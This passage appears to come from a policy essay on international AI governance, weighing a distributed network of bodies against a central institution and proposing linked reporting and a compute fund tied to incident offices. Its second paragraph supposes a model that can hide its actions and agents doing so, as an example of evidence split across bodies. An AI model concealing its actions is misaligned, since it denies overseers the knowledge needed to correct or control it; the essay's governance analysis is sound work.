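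Several functions are already partly performed by international bodies. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* examines how this distributed system could adapt to future needs. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) considers strengthening the weak regime complex more realistic than creating a powerful central institution. This seems right for reporting, evaluations and research, where bodies or working methods exist and states can improve them without settling their larger disputes. It is less convincing for limits on development, because no existing body has the authority to inspect frontier laboratories, and connecting several weak bodies would not create that authority.

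Separate bodies also need deliberate links. Suppose a safety institute finds that a model can hide its actions, an incident office receives reports of agents doing so, and a cloud regulator knows which companies are training similar models. Each has part of the evidence for a warning that none of them could give alone. Common definitions and a duty to pass on serious findings would be enough to connect them without a merger.

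Bargaining is harder to divide among separate bodies. Poorer states want access to AI, while many of the governments that could pay for it want better security and earlier warnings. If each function is negotiated separately, the two groups cannot trade access for security and warnings. A fund for computing time could make part of its support conditional on the recipient having a working office for reporting incidents, and could also pay for that office. Separate bodies would still handle access and reporting, but a government that cares mainly about access would have a reason to take part in reporting.
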